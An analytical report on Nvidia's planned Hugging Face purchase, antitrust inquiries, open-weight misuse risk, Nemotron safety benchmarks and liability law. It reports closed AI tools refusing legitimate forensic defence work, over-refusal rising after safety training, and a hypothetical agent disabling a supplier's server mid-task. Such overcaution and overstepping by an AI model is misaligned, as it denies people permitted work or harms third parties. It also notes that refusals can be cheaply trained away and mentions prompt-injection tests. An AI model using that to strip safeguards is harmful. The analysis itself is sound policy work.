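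Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, so the two were still separate companies in December 2026. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use Hugging Face's site. Nvidia is already its largest contributor, with over 500 models and 250 datasets. In the announcement, Huang wrote that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had approached him about the sale.

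Huang promised that the site would accept models from every developer and that users could run them on any cloud and any make of chip. His most specific promise was that "NVIDIA compute will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face." Nvidia could still favour its own products without forcing anyone to use them. It could make its chips the default choice, prepare new models for its chips a few weeks before anyone else's, or place Nemotron higher in search results.

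The announcement didn't set an end date for the promises or name anyone outside Nvidia to check them. Huang resigned ten weeks later. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, thought Nvidia had shown that it could operate without its founder but hadn't shown who would decide its direction. Dropping the promises would do some harm to a new chief executive's reputation, but a blog post is weak protection for a site that so many competitors use.

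Nvidia has little reason to push Qwen or Kimi off Hugging Face, since those models also help sell its chips and the site would lose most of its value without them. It has a much stronger reason to disadvantage AMD or Google's TPUs. If owning Hugging Face won or protected 1% of Nvidia's data-center sales, that would be worth about $800 million in gross profit each quarter at the October rate, enough to recover the purchase price in about four years.

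Users have some protection because developers can copy weights to another site, and Alibaba already runs one called ModelScope. Moving Hugging Face's 18 million users is harder. They go there because everyone else does, and much of their software downloads models from it automatically. Nvidia could therefore favour its own chips slightly without losing many users. It would also get private information about what 200,000 companies do with models, which would help fill the gap Catanzaro described in its knowledge of how people use Nemotron.

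TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) reported mounting concerns about neutrality before Nvidia had confirmed the deal. AI specialists had similar worries about open access when Nvidia bought SchedMD in 2025, according to 鲍. SchedMD makes open-source software that many supercomputers use to schedule their work, and Nvidia promised to keep it open too. If Nvidia keeps that promise, its assurances about Hugging Face will be easier to believe.

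### The competition inquiries

On 28 October Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking how the purchase would affect competition. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials wanted to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use the site against rivals. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not those questions, as EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) pointed out. The department declined to comment.

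Asking questions is an early step. As of 29 October the department had not publicly challenged the purchase or issued a second request, 方 reported. A second request demands detailed documents, and companies normally can't complete a merger until they answer it. Nvidia and Hugging Face mostly sell different things, so the purchase wouldn't cause the harm that is easiest to prove, the loss of a major direct competitor. Officials would have to show that Nvidia could use the site to weaken other chip makers or model developers and would profit from doing so.

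The questions are part of a wider investigation into Nvidia that began under President Biden. According to Stan, it covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and whether it pressured buyers. The department has also examined a $20 billion deal in which Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a start-up that designs inference chips, and hired its top executives. Officials want to know whether Nvidia chose this arrangement instead of buying Groq to avoid a merger review. The same question could come up if Nvidia hired most of Reflection AI's researchers instead of buying the company.

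The most serious allegation may be that Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If officials found evidence of this, they would have more reason to doubt that Nvidia would treat other chip makers fairly on Hugging Face. But an investigation isn't proof of wrongdoing, and many end without a lawsuit. French authorities are also investigating Nvidia.

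The politics of the inquiry are unclear. A Justice Department spokesperson said the department would keep prioritising the advance of "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI, which doesn't suggest it is eager to obstruct the largest American chip maker. But the inquiry has continued under two presidents of different parties, and there is no sign that President Trump is directly involved in it.

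Regulators could approve the purchase on condition that Nvidia keeps Huang's promises for a fixed number of years, with an outside monitor and penalties for breaking them. That would suit companies such as Mistral AI, which publishes open models on Hugging Face while working with Nvidia on another. A monitor could check fairly easily whether Nvidia was obeying a rule against excluding AMD's chips, but it would be much harder to tell whether Nvidia's engineers were slow to fix a fault that affected only AMD's customers.

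## Misuse, security and the dispute over open release

Regulators can attach conditions to Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face and enforce them for years, but neither they nor Nvidia can do much about a model once people have downloaded it.

### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a closed model sees users' requests. It can block dangerous ones, close an abuser's account, fix a weakness for all users at once and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these powers over any copy of them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares open-weight policy in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, adds that users can get around the safeguards inside the model. During post-training, developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the model further and weaken those refusals. Nvidia also publishes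 base models, which haven't had most of this post-training.

Closed models don't prevent misuse either, because criminals can disguise their requests, open new accounts or buy access from someone else. But the owner of a closed model has a chance to notice the misuse.

### How much risk Nemotron adds

Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If a closed laboratory withholds a model because it is too good at breaking into computers, an open-weight model with similar skill will probably appear about half a year later. Defenders have roughly that long to find and repair the flaws such a model could exploit.

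In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people who combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but otherwise not new, and it thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The harm so far therefore comes from more attacks of a familiar kind, carried out with both open and closed models.

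Nemotron probably adds little to what criminals can already do, because an attacker can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable open-weight model, instead. But Nemotron's tokens are cheap to produce, which may matter more than intelligence to someone who tries the same simple attack on ten thousand companies. Defenders who scan their own software also benefit from cheap tokens, but they have to repair every serious flaw because an attacker needs only one.

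### The case for openness as defence

Nvidia and its partners argue that open models help defenders more than attackers because outsiders can inspect them for weaknesses, security teams can run them without sending confidential evidence to another company, and no single supplier can cut everyone off. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), accepts part of this argument. It credits open weights with more transparency and wider testing, but also warns of risks that closed models don't have.

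Nvidia's best example in favor of open release is an intrusion at Hugging Face. Sweezy (2026), in *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*, reports that closed AI tools blocked Hugging Face's forensic work because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware and used it to go through more than 17,000 actions and stop the intrusion.

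This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no outside company can restrict. It is weaker evidence for Nemotron in particular, since GLM 5.2 is Chinese. Closed-model companies could solve much of the problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version in advance, although a small company under attack may not have gone through vetting.

The example featured in the July 2026 launch of the Open Secure AI Alliance. Its founders, including Microsoft, Cisco, Dell, IBM, Salesforce and SpaceX's AI division, committed to building and sharing open security technology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed out. By joining, OpenAI and Anthropic would have endorsed a case built partly on the failings of products like theirs. Most of the founders named here earn their money from hardware, software or services that they can sell with anyone's model, so neither group's position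 is much evidence about the merits.

The Nemotron Coalition has added cybersecurity companies, whose data should make Nemotron 4 better at recognising malware and faulty code. These skills are useful to both defenders and attackers, who must find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. Nvidia could reduce the risk of misuse by training on examples of repair rather than attack, but it has not described the data.

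Nvidia also offers software that limits what an agent can do while it runs. ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026) covered one such platform in September, after AI companies had disclosed a series of incidents. In December, Nvidia listed Perplexity, Nous Research, CrowdStrike and Databricks among the adopters of OpenShell, its secure runtime for agents. These tools protect a business from its own agents but don't restrain attackers, who have no reason to install them.

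### Model Risk Bench

In October 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft published a paper on the risks that companies take on with open-weight models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, describes the paper as a shared list of risks with tests and controls. On 1 December Nvidia announced Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that applies this work. A company tests a model, post-trains it to fix the weaknesses and then tests it again.

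According to 杨, Cisco contributed models and tools that check code, watch agents' tool use, protect personal information, trace a model's origin and filter content. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, is working with Nvidia on monitors that look for signs of harmful intent in the model's internal calculations. Such monitors could allow a more precise response than a refusal, but only if a system's operator chooses to run them.

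Some of the risks had no public test, so the data company Scale AI wrote its own, described in *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026). It also post-trained two Nemotron models and published the results in *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026). Each test pairs requests the model should decline with similar ones it should carry out, because a model could otherwise get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

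| What Scale AI measured | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score on 500 dangerous prompts, with reasoning (lower is better) | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| The same score without reasoning | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Over-refusal on 500 harmless look-alikes, with reasoning (lower is better) | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| Requests for improper profiling of people that the model declined | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 8% | 59% |
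| Planted instructions to waste tokens that the model ignored | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 47% | 93% |

Profiling here means sorting people by traits the model guesses, such as picking out job candidates who are probably foreign-born. The trained Bolt still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions of these tasks. In tenant screening and enforcement, two areas missing from its training data, it declined 54% of the profiling requests, so it had learned something more general than a list of forbidden questions. But it still complied with about four in ten.

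Reasoning made a bigger difference than safety training. Lightning's risk score was lower with reasoning before any safety training (25.8) than without reasoning afterwards (38.1). In another test, it flagged that a question lacked a necessary fact 86% of the time with reasoning and 37% without. Businesses often turn reasoning off to save tokens, and this evidence suggests that doing so makes the model considerably less safe.

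The first stage of Lightning's training, which used only worked examples, lowered the risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without increasing refusals of harmless requests. The later stages lowered the score further but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. A hospital or a chemistry teacher might reasonably prefer the model from the first stage.

Scale AI sells post-training, so it has an interest in large gains, and it wrote the profiling test itself. Its numbers are still useful because it also reported the side effects. The profiling training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186, which almost any company could afford. Such low costs also help people who want to remove safeguards.

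Scale AI gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency whose network has no outside connection. The agency chooses the model and the analyst can't change it, so a model with better judgement reduces a real risk. But a criminal can download a version without the extra training. Model Risk Bench therefore mainly addresses the risks to companies that use open models, and does much less about the risks to everyone else.

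NVIDIA presents the suite as a framework for enterprises and has not tied the release of Nemotron 4 to it. NVIDIA could easily do so by publishing the scores with the weights and stating beforehand which results would delay the release.

### Nvidia's own tests and policy

Nvidia did some safety training on Nemotron 3 Ultra. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists safety among the kinds of environment used in the model's reinforcement learning, and the pretraining data included worked answers to questions about moral dilemmas. But none of the 35 scores for Ultra in the model card's benchmark table (NVIDIA, 2026) measures whether it refuses dangerous requests or how much it could help someone with an attack. The closest one measures how often it avoids making up facts. The card leaves further testing to the companies that build products with the model.

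The most informative way to test an open-weight model is to assume that someone will remove its safeguards. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking and measured what they could do. This kind of test comes closer than a refusal score to measuring the model a determined attacker would have, because a refusal score applies only to the model as Nvidia publishes it.

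Nvidia's policy on frontier risks, set out in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), rates each model from 1 to 5 for intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The highest of the three ratings sets the model's level. At level 4, the head of the business unit has to approve a detailed assessment. At level 5, an independent committee, such as Nvidia's own ethics committee, has to approve it. A model with a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" or an agent that acts without a user's approval belongs at level 5, so Nemotron 4 could well belong there.

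The policy then scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Higher numbers are worse, so a hazard scores higher if it is hard to detect. The formula helps explain why open release matters even if it doesn't make an attack more likely. The ratings in this example are invented but use Nvidia's scale.

| | Hosted service | Published weights |
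|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Low: 2 | Low: 2 |
| Duration | Transient: 0.5 | Permanent: 2 |
| Speed of onset | Rapid: 1 | Rapid: 1 |
| Detectability | Easy to detect: 0.5 | Hard to detect: 1 |
| Predictability | Uniform: 1 | Uniform: 1 |
| Risk | 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5 | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 |

Many of the policy's remedies work only on a hosted service. In Simkin and colleagues' disinformation example, blocking harmful prompts, limiting the rate of requests and adding a hidden watermark to the output together reduce the risk from 49 to 5. Someone who runs the weights privately can leave out all three controls. The policy's last resort, removing a model from the market, doesn't affect copies that people already have. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer has fewer ways to reduce risk once a model is available for download, but they don't specify a level of any ability, such as hacking,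 at which Nvidia would refuse to publish a model.

The policy also defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced models in existence. Nvidia said in August 2025 that it had none in development. By that definition, Nemotron 4 could equal the best closed models and still not be a frontier model, although Nvidia formed the coalition to build "frontier" models. Simkin and colleagues promised regular updates, and publishing one that covers jointly built models before early 2027 would be sensible.

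Nvidia commits to some useful steps before release. It scans models with Garak, its public tool for finding weaknesses in language models, and has experts try to provoke harmful answers. If a model shows frontier capabilities, Nvidia will at first let only essential staff access its weights. That fits the tiered approach in *Beyond the Binary*, where a developer widens access as evidence of safety improves. Nvidia could give Nemotron 4 to outside testers for some weeks before it publishes the weights, while it can still reconsider the release.

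### What the law might require

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were pending in the US Congress on 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Likely effect on an open frontier model |
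|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Evaluation, and a possible block, but no fixed federal standard to meet |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | No publication of the weights until the regulator agrees |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for developers | Scrutiny during training, and claims from people whom the model harms |

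A power to block models is much less useful after an open release, because the government could order Nvidia to take the files down but copies already downloaded would keep working. Approval before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one, whose owner can correct a mistake later. Regulators would also have to decide whether to test the model as published or with its safeguards removed.

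The SAFE AI Act could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028, long after the planned release of Nemotron 4 Super.

In an open letter in July, Huang asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". ComplexDiscovery lists Mistral AI and CrowdStrike among the signatories. The companies' argument is reasonable for models weaker than those already available from China, since blocking an American one would inconvenience its users and stop few attackers. The argument fails for a model that is the first of its kind to be freely available, because releasing it creates a new danger.

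The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. At six operations per active parameter per token, Ultra's pretraining took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. A trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 with a tenth of its parameters active would exceed it after about 17 trillion training tokens, fewer than Nvidia used for Ultra.

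### Who would be liable

Suppose a logistics company runs an agent built on Nemotron 4, and the agent disables a supplier's server while trying to finish a task. The supplier would most likely sue the logistics company, which chose to run the agent. The logistics company might then have nobody to pass the cost to. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), from the American law firm Cooley, warns that companies hosting their own open-weight models may lack the protection that many providers of hosted services offer against legal claims. Nvidia gives its models away under a licence that doesn't include this protection.

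The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so the supplier could also sue the model's developer. The licence would do little to protect the developer, because the supplier never agreed to it. The draft's wording seems to cover accidents better than misuse, since a criminal who uses a model in a deliberate attack intends the harm.

With the coalition's model, much would depend on who counts as a developer. Nvidia is the obvious candidate, because it supplies the computing, controls the release and owns the name. Mistral AI would be a strong second candidate if it helped with the pretraining. It is harder to judge whether the other members would count. In March Nvidia wrote that members would "collaborate on the development of an open model", and a lawyer for the supplier would certainly quote this to argue that they are developers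 too. But training mixes everyone's data into the same weights, so it would be very hard to prove that one company's practice tasks or malware samples caused an accident.

A broad definition could drive small members away, since a start-up that contributed free training environments could not insure itself against every use of the finished model. Small members might ask Nvidia to cover their legal costs, which it could easily afford. The European rules avoid much of this problem for regulatory duties by placing them on the provider, the company that develops a model or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. For a model called Nemotron, that would be Nvidia. The rules do not avoid the problem for lawsuits over damage.
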